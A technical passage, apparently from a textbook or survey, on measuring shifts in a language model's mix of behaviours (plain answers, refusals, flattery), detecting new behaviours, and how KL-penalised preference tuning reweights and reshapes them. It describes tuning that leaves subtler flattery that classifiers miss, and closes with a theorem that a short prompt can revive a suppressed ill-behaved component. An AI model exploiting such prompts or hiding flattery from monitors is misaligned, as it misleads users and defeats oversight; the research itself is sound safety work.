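Suppose the developer knows the ratios exactly and uses the classifier to build fine-tuning data from the source model's own responses, keeping them in proportion to the ratio for their label. The resulting data contain about 75% plain answers, 15% refusals and 10% flattery, which is twice the intended share of flattery. Some flattery is mislabelled as plain answers, so the filter increases its share along with that of the real plain answers. Discarding every response labelled as flattery would still leave about 6% flattery. The classifier cannot filter flattery down to the target, even though it can measure flattery to within a point or two, because filtering depends on labelling individual responses correctly,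 whereas measurement requires only that the errors be predictable on average.

Accurate labels would solve this problem but not the difficulties of training. The standard approach is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's contribution to the training objective by its ratio. Garg and colleagues caution that this may be problematic for large neural networks, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of the weights fades as training goes on. This is probably because a network large enough to fit every example eventually does so, whatever the weights. Fine-tuning a language model for a single pass over the data might preserve more of the effect, but the theorems don't cover that case either.

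Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they left the classifier unchanged and adjusted its output probabilities to the estimated mix. Under severe shift, accuracy rose slightly, but the proportion of each class correctly identified, averaged across classes, fell markedly because the classifier now missed more examples of the rare classes. Under milder shift, the adjustment made no significant difference to accuracy. So even for classifiers, which these methods were developed for, better ratios did not reliably lead to a better model. A developer who wants to know whether training has reached the target mix has to sample from the trained model and measure the mix again, with new labels to check that the old confusion matrix still applies.

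## Detecting a target that no mix of existing behaviours can produce

The estimators described so far assume that the target contains only the behaviours on the developer's list. Suppose instead that the fine-tuned model answers plainly 70% of the time, refuses 10% of the time, never flatters, and asks the user a clarifying question the remaining 20% of the time. Asking a clarifying question is not one of the three source behaviours, so the classifier has no label for it and classifies each one as a plain answer, a refusal or flattery. BBSE still returns an estimate, which may look normal.

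### How the standard estimator fails

If the classifier labels half of the clarifying questions as plain answers and half as refusals, its labels for the whole target are 73.5% plain answers, 22.5% refusals and 4% flattery. The correction from the previous section turns these figures into about 80.8%, 20.6% and −1.4%. The correction gives an impossible negative share because the classifier mislabels 5% of plain answers and 5% of refusals as flattery. Any mix of the three known behaviours would therefore produce at least 5% flattery labels, but this target produces only 4%.

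Now suppose that the classifier labels 50% of the clarifying questions as plain answers, 30% as refusals and 20% as flattery. Its overall output is then 73.5% plain answers, 18.5% refusals and 8% flattery, which the correction changes to about 79.8%, 15.9% and 4.3%. These estimates are all within one percentage point of the developer's target of 80%, 15% and 5%, so the developer would conclude that fine-tuning had worked, even though a fifth of the responses are clarifying questions that nobody asked for.

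The calculation raises no error because an invertible matrix gives exactly one solution for any reported mix. In effect, the inversion replaces the clarifying questions with whatever mix of known behaviours would receive the same labels. That mix is 54% plain answers, 53% refusals and −7% flattery in the first case, and 49%, 29% and 21% in the second. A fifth of each figure ends up in the estimate. The first case's estimate for flattery is negative only because the target contains no real flattery to offset it. If 5% of the target had been flattery instead of plain answers, the estimate for flattery would have been 3.6%.

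Chance can also produce a negative share. With 1,000 target responses and 200 labelled source responses of each behaviour, the estimate of −1.4% has a standard error of about 2 points. A behaviour that has disappeared from the target will get a negative estimate about half the time.

Many implementations remove negative weights before anyone sees them. Lipton and colleagues set them to zero before retraining a classifier, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for its mistakes on that class. *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching* (Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) builds a non-negativity constraint into the estimator and finds that this makes it slightly more accurate. Maximum likelihood estimation allows only non-negative weights. These methods are sensible if the list of behaviours is complete, but a developer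 who doubts this should look at the unconstrained solution first.

### Testing whether any mix fits

With three labels and three behaviours, the reported mix contains two free numbers, and so does the unknown true mix. Nothing is left over to check the fit. A classifier with more outputs than behaviours leaves something over. Suppose that the developer splits the label "plain answer" according to whether the classifier was confident or hesitant:

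| Classifier reports | True plain answer | True refusal | True flattery | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer, confident | 85% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Plain answer, hesitant | 5% | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Refusal | 5% | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Flattery | 5% | 5% | 75% | 20% |

The developer can measure only the first three columns. If the target were 79.8% plain answers, 15.9% refusals and 4.3% flattery, the classifier would give the hesitant label to 5.1% of responses, but it gives that label to 11.9%. With the sample sizes above, the gap is roughly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The test would miss the new behaviour if clarifying questions made up less than about 9% of the target, because the gap would then be within two standard errors. Even unlimited target responses would lower that threshold only to about 7%, because the classifier's error rates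 would still be uncertain.

Dussap and colleagues describe the general version, which they call distribution feature matching. Each response gets a list of numerical features, such as the classifier's outputs or a neural network's summary of the text. Let Φ(P_k) be the average features of behaviour k and Φ(Q) those of the target. The estimated mix is

α̂ = argmin_α ‖Σ_k α_k Φ(P_k) − Φ(Q)‖²

with non-negative weights α_k that sum to one. The averages that the known behaviours can produce form a convex hull, a triangle in the running example, and the estimator picks the point of the triangle nearest to the target. The distance that remains is the residual. BBSE is the special case in which the features record only the label and the weights may be negative, and Dussap and colleagues point out that its residual is then always zero.

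The residual depends on the choice of features. If the average features of the clarifying questions lie inside the triangle, no amount of data will produce a residual. Choosing features that separate the known behaviours as widely as possible, which is the usual advice, makes the estimated mix more precise. But features that distinguish flattery from refusals perfectly may be useless for noticing clarifying questions.

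Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that can use the whole response. The developer weights each labelled source response by the estimated ratio for its behaviour. In the second case above, the weights are 1.33 for plain answers, 0.79 for refusals and 0.21 for flattery. If only the mix has changed, the weighted source sample should resemble the target sample in every respect, which the developer can check with a kernel two-sample test. The test uses a function called a kernel to score how similar pairs of responses are. From these scores it computes the distance between the two samples' average features, even if there are infinitely many features. If only the mix has changed, sampling error and uncertainty in the ratios should be enough to explain that distance. In this case, the target would contain far more responses that end in a question mark than the weighted source sample, and a kernel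 sensitive to that difference would detect it.

With a suitable kernel, such a test can in principle detect any difference between two distributions. But Lipton and colleagues note that two-sample tests become much harder as the number of dimensions grows, so they prefer to compare classifier outputs when they only want to know whether the mix has changed. For text, the developer has to compromise between a short list of features, which may miss the new behaviour, and a long one, which needs an impractical amount of data.

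DetectShift, a set of tests from Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, examines the label-shift assumption directly, but requires labels for some target responses. It relies on the KL divergence, which is zero only if two distributions are identical, and on the fact that the divergence splits into two parts:

total difference = difference in the mix + average difference within each behaviour

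For a pure shift from (60%, 20%, 20%) to (80%, 15%, 5%), the total is about 0.12, all of which comes from the change in the mix. The developer tests whether the second part is zero in four steps.

1. Pool the labelled source and target responses and divide them into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a new classifier to predict, from a response and its behaviour label, whether it came from the source or the target. Its odds give an estimate of the total difference on the test set.
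3. Subtract the difference in the mix.
4. Shuffle the "source" and "target" tags at random among test responses with the same behaviour label, recompute the result and repeat many times.

The shuffling keeps each behaviour as common as before but removes any difference in what it looks like. If the original result is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the developer rejects label shift. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level, here 5%, even if the classifier from step 2 is poor. A poor classifier only makes real changes harder to detect.

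If human labellers can answer "none of these", they will find the clarifying questions without any test. If they have to choose one of three labels, they will probably label most of the clarifying questions as plain answers. The responses labelled as plain answers will then differ between the source and the target, which DetectShift can detect. As with the confusion matrix, the developer should keep different kinds of prompt separate, because pooling them can make a pure re-weighting look like a change in the behaviours.

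### How much of the target is new

A developer who has rejected label shift will want to know how much of the target the known behaviours fail to explain. With a single known behaviour, statisticians call this mixture proportion estimation. The target F is a mixture

F = κH + (1 − κ)G

where H is the known behaviour, G is everything else, and κ is the unknown share of H. The developer has samples from F and H but none from G.

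The data put an upper limit on κ, the largest share of the target that plain answers can make up. If half of all plain answers contain a numbered list but only 35% of target responses do, plain answers can make up at most 70% of the target, since a larger share would produce too many lists. In general, κ is at most F(S)/H(S) for any set S of responses, where F(S) and H(S) are the fractions of target responses and plain answers that fall in S. The smallest of these ratios over all possible sets is the maximal proportion of H in F, written κ(F|H).

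The data set no lower limit on κ, the share of known behaviours, because one can always move some of the known mix H into the new component G. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the formula for one known component, and *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives it for several. In the running example, the target is 80% known behaviours and 20% clarifying questions, but it can be described equally well as 60% known behaviours and 40% of a new behaviour that asks clarifying questions half the time and otherwise acts like the known ones.

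Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, rule out the second description by assuming irreducibility, which here means that G contains no share of H. Under this assumption κ equals the maximal proportion. Without it,

κ(F|H) = κ + (1 − κ) κ(G|H)

so estimates of the known share come out too high. If a tenth of what the new behaviour produces is indistinguishable from the known behaviours, the estimate in the running example is 80% + 20% × 0.1 = 82%, which leaves 18% for the new behaviour instead of 20%.

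This bias doesn't matter for testing whether re-weighting can reach the target. The target is inside the span exactly when some mix of known behaviours accounts for all of it, so it is enough to know the largest share that known behaviours could explain, which the data determine. The developer needs to assume irreducibility only to interpret the remainder as the true frequency of a separate behaviour.

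Irreducibility often fails. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) shows that the assumption requires some observations that almost certainly come from the known component, with the probability equal to 1 or as close to 1 as one likes. A detector looking for radioactive caesium may have no such observations, because background radiation covers all the energies that caesium emits. Zhu and colleagues prove that partial knowledge can replace the assumption. Suppose that 40% of target responses contain a numbered list, against 50% of known plain answers, so plain answers can make up at most 80% of the target. If human judges find that seven in eight of the target responses with lists are plain answers, the true share is 7/8 × 80% = 70%. Even with only an upper bound on the judges' figure, the paper's estimate is no more biased than the 80%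 ceiling, given enough data.

Blanchard and colleagues also prove that the best way to separate target responses from known ones is also the best way to separate new responses from known ones, even without any labelled new responses. This holds because the ratio of target to known probability for a response equals κ + (1 − κ)G/H, which rises whenever G/H does. To find out what the new behaviour is, a developer can therefore train a classifier to distinguish the re-weighted source sample from the target, then read the responses it most confidently assigns to the target. Blanchard and colleagues give a confidence interval for the new share, which is one-sided because the data cannot rule out a larger share.

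### Several known behaviours and a new one

With several known behaviours, the developer has to estimate their changed proportions together with the share of the target that comes from new behaviour. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines this problem as one where label shift holds for the known classes, but one new class may appear in the target.

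They prove that the shares can be identified only if there is a set of responses that the new behaviour never produces and on which the known behaviours differ enough for their shares to be calculated. This condition is not sufficient, because two such sets can imply different shares. Either of two stronger conditions is sufficient. Strong positivity requires each known behaviour to have some responses that no other behaviour, known or new, produces. Separability requires that the new behaviour never produce a response that any known behaviour does.

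Strong positivity suggests estimating the shares of plain answers, refusals and flattery separately, each time treating one behaviour as known and everything else as unknown, and then assigning the remainder to the new behaviour. This works badly with many classes, because the errors in the separate estimates add up in the remainder. Garg and colleagues instead propose PULSE, which uses the separate estimates only for the relative shares of the known classes.

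1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data. For each class, find a range of high scores that almost no other class reaches, and compare how often source and target cases fall in it. If 60% of known plain answers score that high but only 42% of target responses do, the share of plain answers is about 70%.
2. Rescale the known shares to sum to one. In the running example, 70%, 10% and 0% become 87.5%, 12.5% and 0%.
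3. Resample the source data to match this mix.
4. Compare the resampled source with the target. Only one share is now unknown, that of the new class, and mixture proportion estimation can find it. The same step trains a classifier to recognise members of the new class.

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets, hiding some classes from the source data and merging them into one new class. PULSE was 10 to 25% more accurate than earlier methods for handling new classes. The table shows the average error in the estimated share of the new class, in percentage points, on two image datasets and on posts from 20 online discussion groups.

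| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate for each known class | 3.6 | 29.8 | 37.3 |
| Source against target, without resampling | 33.1 | 4.6 | 17.6 |
| PULSE | 0.8 | 7.8 | 6.1 |

Of the three methods, only PULSE never fails badly, although the simple comparison of source and target beat it on CIFAR-100. An error of 6 points on text is small compared with a new behaviour that makes up 20% of the target, but large enough to hide one that makes up 5%. The conditions were also favourable, because the experiments were designed so that the known classes looked the same in source and target.

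Liu and colleagues object that the conditions behind PULSE are hard to enforce and fail for many common distributions, including the normal distribution, which never gives any region zero probability. Their alternative allows the new class to overlap completely with the known ones but restricts its shape. Every class must have the form

f_k(y) = f_0(y) exp(a_k + b_k · φ(y))

where f_0 is one of the known classes and may have any shape, φ(y) is a list of features chosen in advance, and the numbers a_k and b_k differ between classes. In other words, the logarithm of the odds between any two behaviours is a linear function of the features. This removes the ambiguity described above. A behaviour that asks clarifying questions half the time and otherwise acts like the known ones would be a sum of exponentials, which does not have the required form, so only one way of dividing up the target remains.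 Under this model Liu and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for all the shares, which they believe are the first valid ones for this problem.

The estimate depends on an assumption about the shape of a behaviour that nobody has observed on its own. If clarifying questions do not have this shape, the estimated share may be wrong. The identifiability proof also assumes that the new behaviour's share is above zero, so it supports estimating that share but not testing whether there is a new behaviour at all.

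PULSE and the method of Liu and colleagues both require the known behaviours to keep their appearance. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves that strong positivity is not enough without this requirement. For any algorithm, there are cases that satisfy strong positivity where some rule would detect the new class perfectly, but the algorithm is wrong at least half the time on average. Suppose a few of the source's plain answers end in a question, and 20% of target responses do. If plain answers have kept their appearance, most of these questions must come from a new behaviour. Without that assumption, plain answers may simply end in questions more often than before, and the unlabelled target responses would look the same in both cases.

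Chaudhari and colleagues instead assume separability, and that the known classes in the target produce only what the source could also produce. Anything outside the source's range must then be new. Under these conditions, their method outperforms earlier ones on images and product reviews, especially when the new class is rare. However, fine-tuning could easily add a behaviour and alter the old ones in overlapping ways. The developer can then still show that the target lies outside the span of the original behaviours, but cannot tell from unlabelled responses whether a new behaviour or a changed one is responsible.

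### Estimating the known shares anyway

Sometimes the developer only wants the shares of the known behaviours and is willing to treat everything else as noise. Statisticians call a target with such noise contaminated. Dussap and colleagues handle it by letting their estimator's weights sum to less than one. This soft version can leave part of the target unexplained, whereas the original has to divide the clarifying questions among plain answers, refusals and flattery.

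Let a_0 be the contaminated share and Φ(Q_0) the average features of the contamination. With high probability, the error in the estimated shares is at most

(1/√λ) · (3ε_n + ε_m + √(2 a_0 ε_n ‖Φ(Q_0)‖) + ‖ΠΦ(Q_0)‖)

Here λ is larger when the features separate the known behaviours better, and ε_n and ε_m are sampling errors that shrink as the source and target samples grow. ΠΦ(Q_0) is the part of the contamination's features that a weighted sum of the known behaviours' features can reproduce. With enough data, every term vanishes except the one containing ΠΦ(Q_0).

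So contamination does no lasting harm, whatever its share, if its features are at right angles to those of the known behaviours. If they overlap, the bound stays above zero however small a_0 is. This is too pessimistic, because the actual distortion is proportional to a_0, leaving aside sampling error and the limits on the weights. Twice as many clarifying questions therefore distort the estimate twice as much. The result does not protect BBSE, because with three labels and three behaviours, a weighted sum of the known behaviours can reproduce any vector of labels, which makes the overlap complete.

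A Gaussian kernel does better because it gives almost no similarity to responses that are far apart, so contamination that looks nothing like the known behaviours is nearly at right angles to them. Dussap and colleagues tested this with five artificial classes and 10,000 clean target points, adding up to 30% contamination. When the contamination formed a cluster far from the known classes, the soft estimator with a Gaussian kernel was clearly more accurate than the other methods, including the soft version of BBSE. When the cluster lay among the known classes, the advantage disappeared. They also found the advantage on measurements of human blood cells, where they removed one cell type at a time from the source but not from the target. It was larger when the missing type was more common. New behaviours therefore harm the estimate least when they differ so much from the known ones that a reader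 would notice them immediately.

Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves a guarantee for maximum likelihood that does not depend on what the contamination looks like. If the classifier's probabilities are right, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

C · (total error)² ≤ a_0 + (k log(m/k) + ξ)/m

where m is the number of target responses, k the number of known behaviours and C a constant that is smaller when the behaviours are harder to tell apart. The total error is the sum of the absolute errors in the known shares, after rescaling the true ones to sum to one. The same bound holds if a_0 is the proportion of arbitrary outliers in the sample.

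The largest error this bound allows grows with the square root of the contaminated share, so cutting contamination to a quarter halves that error. With three behaviours and 1,000 target responses, k log(m/k)/m is about 1.7%, and contamination well below that adds little to the bound. At 20% contamination, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. In the running example, the rescaled true shares are 87.5%, 12.5% and 0%, and the normal-looking estimate from the start of this section differs from them by a total of about 15 percentage points.

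A robust estimate cannot replace the earlier tests, though, because it barely changes when a small amount of a new behaviour is present. That helps when measuring refusals but makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning has added anything.

### Why checking support is uninformative

Re-weighting requires the target's support, the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability, to lie within the source's. Tasche makes this his main assumption and calls it rather strong, which it is for most statistical problems. But a standard language model gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so the assumption holds for any two such models that share a vocabulary, and checking it cannot reveal a new behaviour. Repeated sampling from the source can show that a response is rare, but not that it is impossible.

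This makes every target reachable if each response counts as its own behaviour. If the behaviours are broader, some targets are unreachable, because every response from the same behaviour gets the same weight. A developer who raised the weight of plain answers to get more answers in Welsh would also get more plain answers in every other language.

Full support also means that the conditions for open-set label shift cannot hold exactly if the new behaviour is the output of a language model, because it could then produce any response. Irreducibility is a weaker condition that can hold even with full support. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, where the known one is at least as wide as the new one. Both cover the whole number line, but the new distribution becomes negligible compared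 with the known one far enough out on one side. When responses have a maximum length, there are only finitely many, so the smallest ratio of new to known probability is above zero and irreducibility fails as well. But the resulting bias is at most that ratio, which is far too small to matter if some responses are a million times more likely under the known behaviours than under the new one.

Conversely, a target can be unreachable even if all of its responses look familiar. Standard novelty detection flags responses that are improbable under the source, and Blanchard and colleagues show that this is the best rule only if novelties are spread evenly over everything the source produces. A single novelty that resembles common responses will look ordinary. Many of them together make such responses more frequent than the known behaviours can explain, but we can detect this excess only by comparing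 whole samples.

Suppose that a source model apologises in half of its refusals, 2% of its plain answers and 2% of its flattering replies. After fine-tuning, 30% of responses contain an apology, but only 15% are refusals. Some mix of the three behaviours could produce either figure alone, but no mix can produce both, so the target lies outside their span. Reaching 30% apologies would take about 58% refusals, while 15% refusals would produce only about 9% apologies. Every sentence in the target may still be one that the source model regularly writes, so a developer who checked the responses one at a time could find nothing unusual in any of them.

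## What preference tuning does to a mixture of behaviours

So far, the target has been a set of responses that somebody supplied. In preference tuning, a common way to align language models, the target comes from human judgements. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives each response y a reward r(y). The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards without moving too far from the source. The best possible outcome of this training has an exact formula, which shows that the training generally changes the behaviours themselves as well as their weights.

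### The optimum

Let p be the source's distribution over responses to one prompt and q the trained model's. The standard objective is

J(q) = Σ_y q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, where KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving. The best q is

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

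To see why, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z, and substitute the result into the objective. Most terms cancel, leaving

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

The first term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is zero if q equals q* and positive otherwise, so only q* maximizes the objective. Compared with the source, q* multiplies the ratio of one response's probability to another's by e (about 2.7) for every β by which the first response's reward is higher. Adding the same constant to all rewards does not change q*.

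*PPO* and *DPO*, two widely used training methods, are both designed to reach this optimum. PPO approaches it by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the model, while DPO uses the formula to eliminate the reward and trains directly on the human comparisons (see the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted the formula as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The source is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence in favour of response y, and q* is the posterior. On their reading, the penalty turns reward maximisation into an update of the source. Without it, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

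Preference tuning resembles conditioning a model on evidence about which persona it is, except that the reward is evidence about individual responses. It can therefore multiply the probabilities of two responses from the same persona by different factors, whereas evidence about personas would multiply both by the same factor.

### Weights and behaviours change together

If the source is a mixture with weights π_k and behaviours p(y|k), the optimum is

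q*(y) = Σ_k (π_k M_k / Z) · (p(y|k) exp(r(y)/β) / M_k), where M_k = Σ_y p(y|k) exp(r(y)/β)

M_k is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses of behaviour k. The first bracket is the behaviour's new weight, so its weight ratio is M_k/Z. The second bracket is the behaviour's new distribution, tilted towards its higher-reward responses. A behaviour keeps its old distribution only if all its responses have the same reward.

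In the running example, suppose half of the flattering responses are blatant and get a reward of −1, while the other half are subtle enough to get 0, like every plain answer and refusal. With β = 0.5, flattery falls from 20% to 12% of responses, and the subtle kind grows from 50% to 88% of the flattery. Lowering β further only reduces flattery to about 11% of responses, nearly all of it subtle. A classifier would probably miss a larger share of this flattery than it did on the source, where the developer measured its error rates.

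A reward unrelated to the mix can also change it. Suppose the developer only wants shorter responses and gives short ones a reward of 1 and the rest 0. If 90% of refusals are short but only 30% of other responses are, then at β = 0.5 refusals rise from 20% to 37%. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026), which concerns another kind of generative model, gives a geometric example in which the source is a mixture of two bell-shaped clusters in the plane and the reward only favours points near the horizontal axis. The optimum flattens both clusters, as intended, but also changes their weights. If both are centred on the axis and equally common, and one is twice as wide as the other, the narrower one's share of the weight approaches two thirds as the reward gets stronger.

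Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, calculate what happens when the rewards themselves form two clusters. They assume that the rewards of the source's responses follow a mixture of two normal distributions with means μ_k and variances σ_k². At the optimum,

- the mean of cluster k rises to μ_k + σ_k²/β,
- its variance stays the same, and
- its weight is multiplied by exp(μ_k/β + σ_k²/(2β²)) and then rescaled.

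The variance matters more as β falls. Suppose one cluster's rewards have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and another's have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. At β = 1, the first cluster gains slightly on the second. At β = 0.5, the second gains on the first by a factor of 1.6, and at β = 0.25 by a factor of 55, despite its lower average reward. This happens because its best responses score higher, and the optimum can concentrate on them when the penalty is weak.

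The assumption has some support. Faria and Smith had a reward model score 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school maths problems and found that the scores formed two roughly normal clusters. They saw the same pattern with two other reward models and suspect that it comes from reward-model training, which pushes the scores of preferred and rejected responses apart. But the clusters are defined by score rather than by behaviours specified in advance, and each may contain many different behaviours.

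How a behaviour changes depends on the reward. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) studies normal clusters of equal width whose reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. At the optimum, every cluster moves towards the target and becomes narrower, which no re-weighting of the original clusters could produce. With a variance of 1 and β = 2, each centre moves halfway to the target and each variance halves.

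### How far the weights move

If each response can come from only one behaviour, and all responses from the same behaviour have the same reward, the optimum is an exact re-weighting of the behaviours. If the wanted behaviour starts at 10% and its reward is 1 higher than that of the unwanted one, its odds rise from 1/9 to exp(1/β)/9. This gives it a share of about 45% at β = 0.5 and about 99.96% at β = 0.1. The table also covers behaviours that start out rarer.

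| Share in the source | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |

Raising the rewarded behaviour's share from 10% to 100% increases the average reward by 0.9 and moves the model by a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.5, the penalty would be 1.15, more than the gain, so the optimum is a partial shift. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be only 0.23.

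With more than two behaviours, these figures are lower bounds, provided the wanted behaviour scores at least 1 higher than each of the others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the general bound for a model that chooses among several problem-solving strategies, and shows that nearly all the weight goes to the best strategy when β is small.

The same β can therefore mean a slight adjustment for one model and a complete takeover for another. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing the target share μ first and calculating β from it. If the wanted behaviour has share A in the source and a reward advantage of 1,

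β = 1 / (log(μ/(1−μ)) + log((1−A)/A))

A target of 90% requires β ≈ 0.23 if the behaviour starts at 10%, but β ≈ 0.45 if it starts at 50%.

### A reward that only re-weights

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. A developer who knows the desired weight ratios w_k can calculate a reward that produces them exactly. The target is q(y) = Σ_k w_k π_k p(y|k). Dividing it by p(y) and applying Bayes' rule gives

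q(y)/p(y) = Σ_k w_k p(k|y)

At the optimum this ratio must equal exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so the reward is

r(y) = β log Σ_k w_k p(k|y) + constant

A behaviour classifier estimates p(k|y), the probability that response y came from behaviour k. If the ratios are the same for every prompt x, the same formula applies to each prompt, except that p(k|x,y) replaces p(k|y) and the constant may vary with the prompt. The same logarithm also appears in the maximum-likelihood objective for estimating the ratios.

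For β = 0.1 and the ratios (4/3, 3/4, 1/4), a clear plain answer gets a reward of 0.029, a clear refusal gets −0.029 and clear flattery gets −0.139. A reply that is equally likely to be a plain answer or flattery gets −0.023, which is higher than −0.055, the average of the rewards for those two behaviours. Using the average instead would make such replies about 27% rarer than the target requires.

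When behaviours overlap like this, the reward varies within a behaviour, so the optimum changes each behaviour's distribution over outputs. These changes cancel when the behaviours are summed, so the total is exactly the target mix of the original behaviours. If the behaviours don't overlap, the reward is constant within each one and the optimum leaves their distributions unchanged.

The reward must match both the penalty and the true probabilities. Halving β after calculating the reward squares the ratios, which in the running example (without overlap) leaves 1% flattery instead of 5%. Replacing p(k|y) with the label from the imperfect classifier described earlier leaves 10% flattery, the same as filtering the data by label and for the same reason. The classifier also mistakes 54% of the remaining flattery for plain answers, up from 20%, because the flattery it mislabels received the plain-answer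 reward.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward of this kind by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer either "1" or "2" in a fixed format. The method raises the reward of the rarer correct answer by β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is in the source, which makes the two answers equally likely at the optimum. This is the re-weighting reward with each answer as its own behaviour. In many runs, the model learned to give both answers almost equally often.

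Training towards the right mix of behaviours can still change the behaviours themselves. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model with an old behaviour and a new one, both normal distributions of the same shape. Training moves the model towards a target mix by minimising KL(q‖target), as the KL-penalised objective does. They prove that an old behaviour that is already correct can drift only because some responses could have come from either behaviour, and that this drift shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the behaviours. By contrast, supervised training on examples of the new behaviour alone drives the old behaviour's weight to zero, even if the model represents both perfectly. Well-separated behaviours are therefore easier to re-weight without changing them, but the training objective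 still has to target the right weights.

### Does the aligned part always grow?

Huang, in *Characterizing Output Distribution Shift under Preference Tuning under the Bradley-Terry Model*, an informal note, applies the optimum to a mixture of an "aligned" distribution A, with weight α, and an "unaligned" distribution U. The result looks like a new mixture,

q*(y) = α_A(y) p_A(y) + α_U(y) p_U(y)

with α_A(y) = α exp(r(y)/β)/Z and α_U(y) = (1−α) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. But these "weights" vary from response to response, so they are not mixing weights in the label-shift sense. Their ratio is the same for every response, α/(1−α), just as it was before training. To get the actual new weight of the aligned part, one has to add up α_A(y) p_A(y) over all responses, which gives αM_A/Z.

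Huang calls this sum the total probability mass and states a theorem that it never falls below α. The theorem assumes that rewards are finite, correlate positively with p_A across all possible responses, and correlate negatively with p_U. The proof replaces r with exp(r/β) and assumes the correlations keep their signs. That assumption does not hold in general, and the theorem is false as stated.

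In one counterexample, the aligned part always gives the same response, with reward 0.5, and the unaligned part chooses uniformly among five others, one with reward 1 and four with reward 0. Both correlations have the required signs. If each part starts at 50%, the aligned part grows to 55% at β = 1 but shrinks to 3% at β = 0.1, because the optimum concentrates on the one unaligned response with the top reward. A reward model that overrates a few bad responses could have this effect in practice. The aligned part grows if and only if M_A exceeds M_U, which the average reward alone does not determine.

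Huang also concludes, correctly, that if all rewards are finite, preference tuning can make the unaligned part smaller but cannot remove it. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is positive for every finite reward, so every response that was possible before training is still possible at the optimum.

### Why a small weight can grow back

A behaviour with a tiny weight rarely appears on ordinary prompts, but by Bayes' rule other prompts can raise its weight again. A prompt multiplies the odds of the unwanted behaviour over the wanted one by a likelihood ratio, which is the prompt's probability under the unwanted behaviour divided by its probability under the wanted one. Preference tuning lowers these odds by a finite factor, so a prompt with a large enough likelihood ratio can cancel the reduction.

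With a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the source shows the unwanted behaviour 90% of the time on an ordinary prompt, the tuned model shows it 0.04% of the time. If the source shows it 99.99% of the time on an unusual prompt, the tuned model still shows it 31% of the time. This assumes that the reward advantage is the same on both prompts and that training reaches the optimum on both.

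Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem, in a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and make three assumptions.

1. The model's distribution over whole texts is a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, whose weight α is above zero.
2. The components remain distinguishable. On text from the ill-behaved component, their predictions for the next sentence differ by a KL divergence of more than some fixed d on average, however much text has come before.
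3. The average score of the ill-behaved component is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

Under these assumptions, for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of at most (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/d sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. Because this length depends on the logarithm of α, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/d sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimate d at 5 to 20 for models in the Llama family, so the increase is less than two sentences. Sampling n responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(n)/d sentences to the required length. They conclude that training which reduces a behaviour without eliminating it cannot protect against every prompt.

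The third assumption is the most demanding. Someone who writes abusive posts also writes shopping lists, so a component made up of that person's writing would not behave badly after every prompt. The first assumption is weak on its own, since any model can be written as a mixture, and Wolf and colleagues leave the question of how real models decompose to future work. They could not extract the components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The original chat model then shifted towards the stand-in roughly as the theory predicts. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the stand-in was part of the original model. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence of the model's output, not a long response, and it doesn't cover separate filters that check the output.

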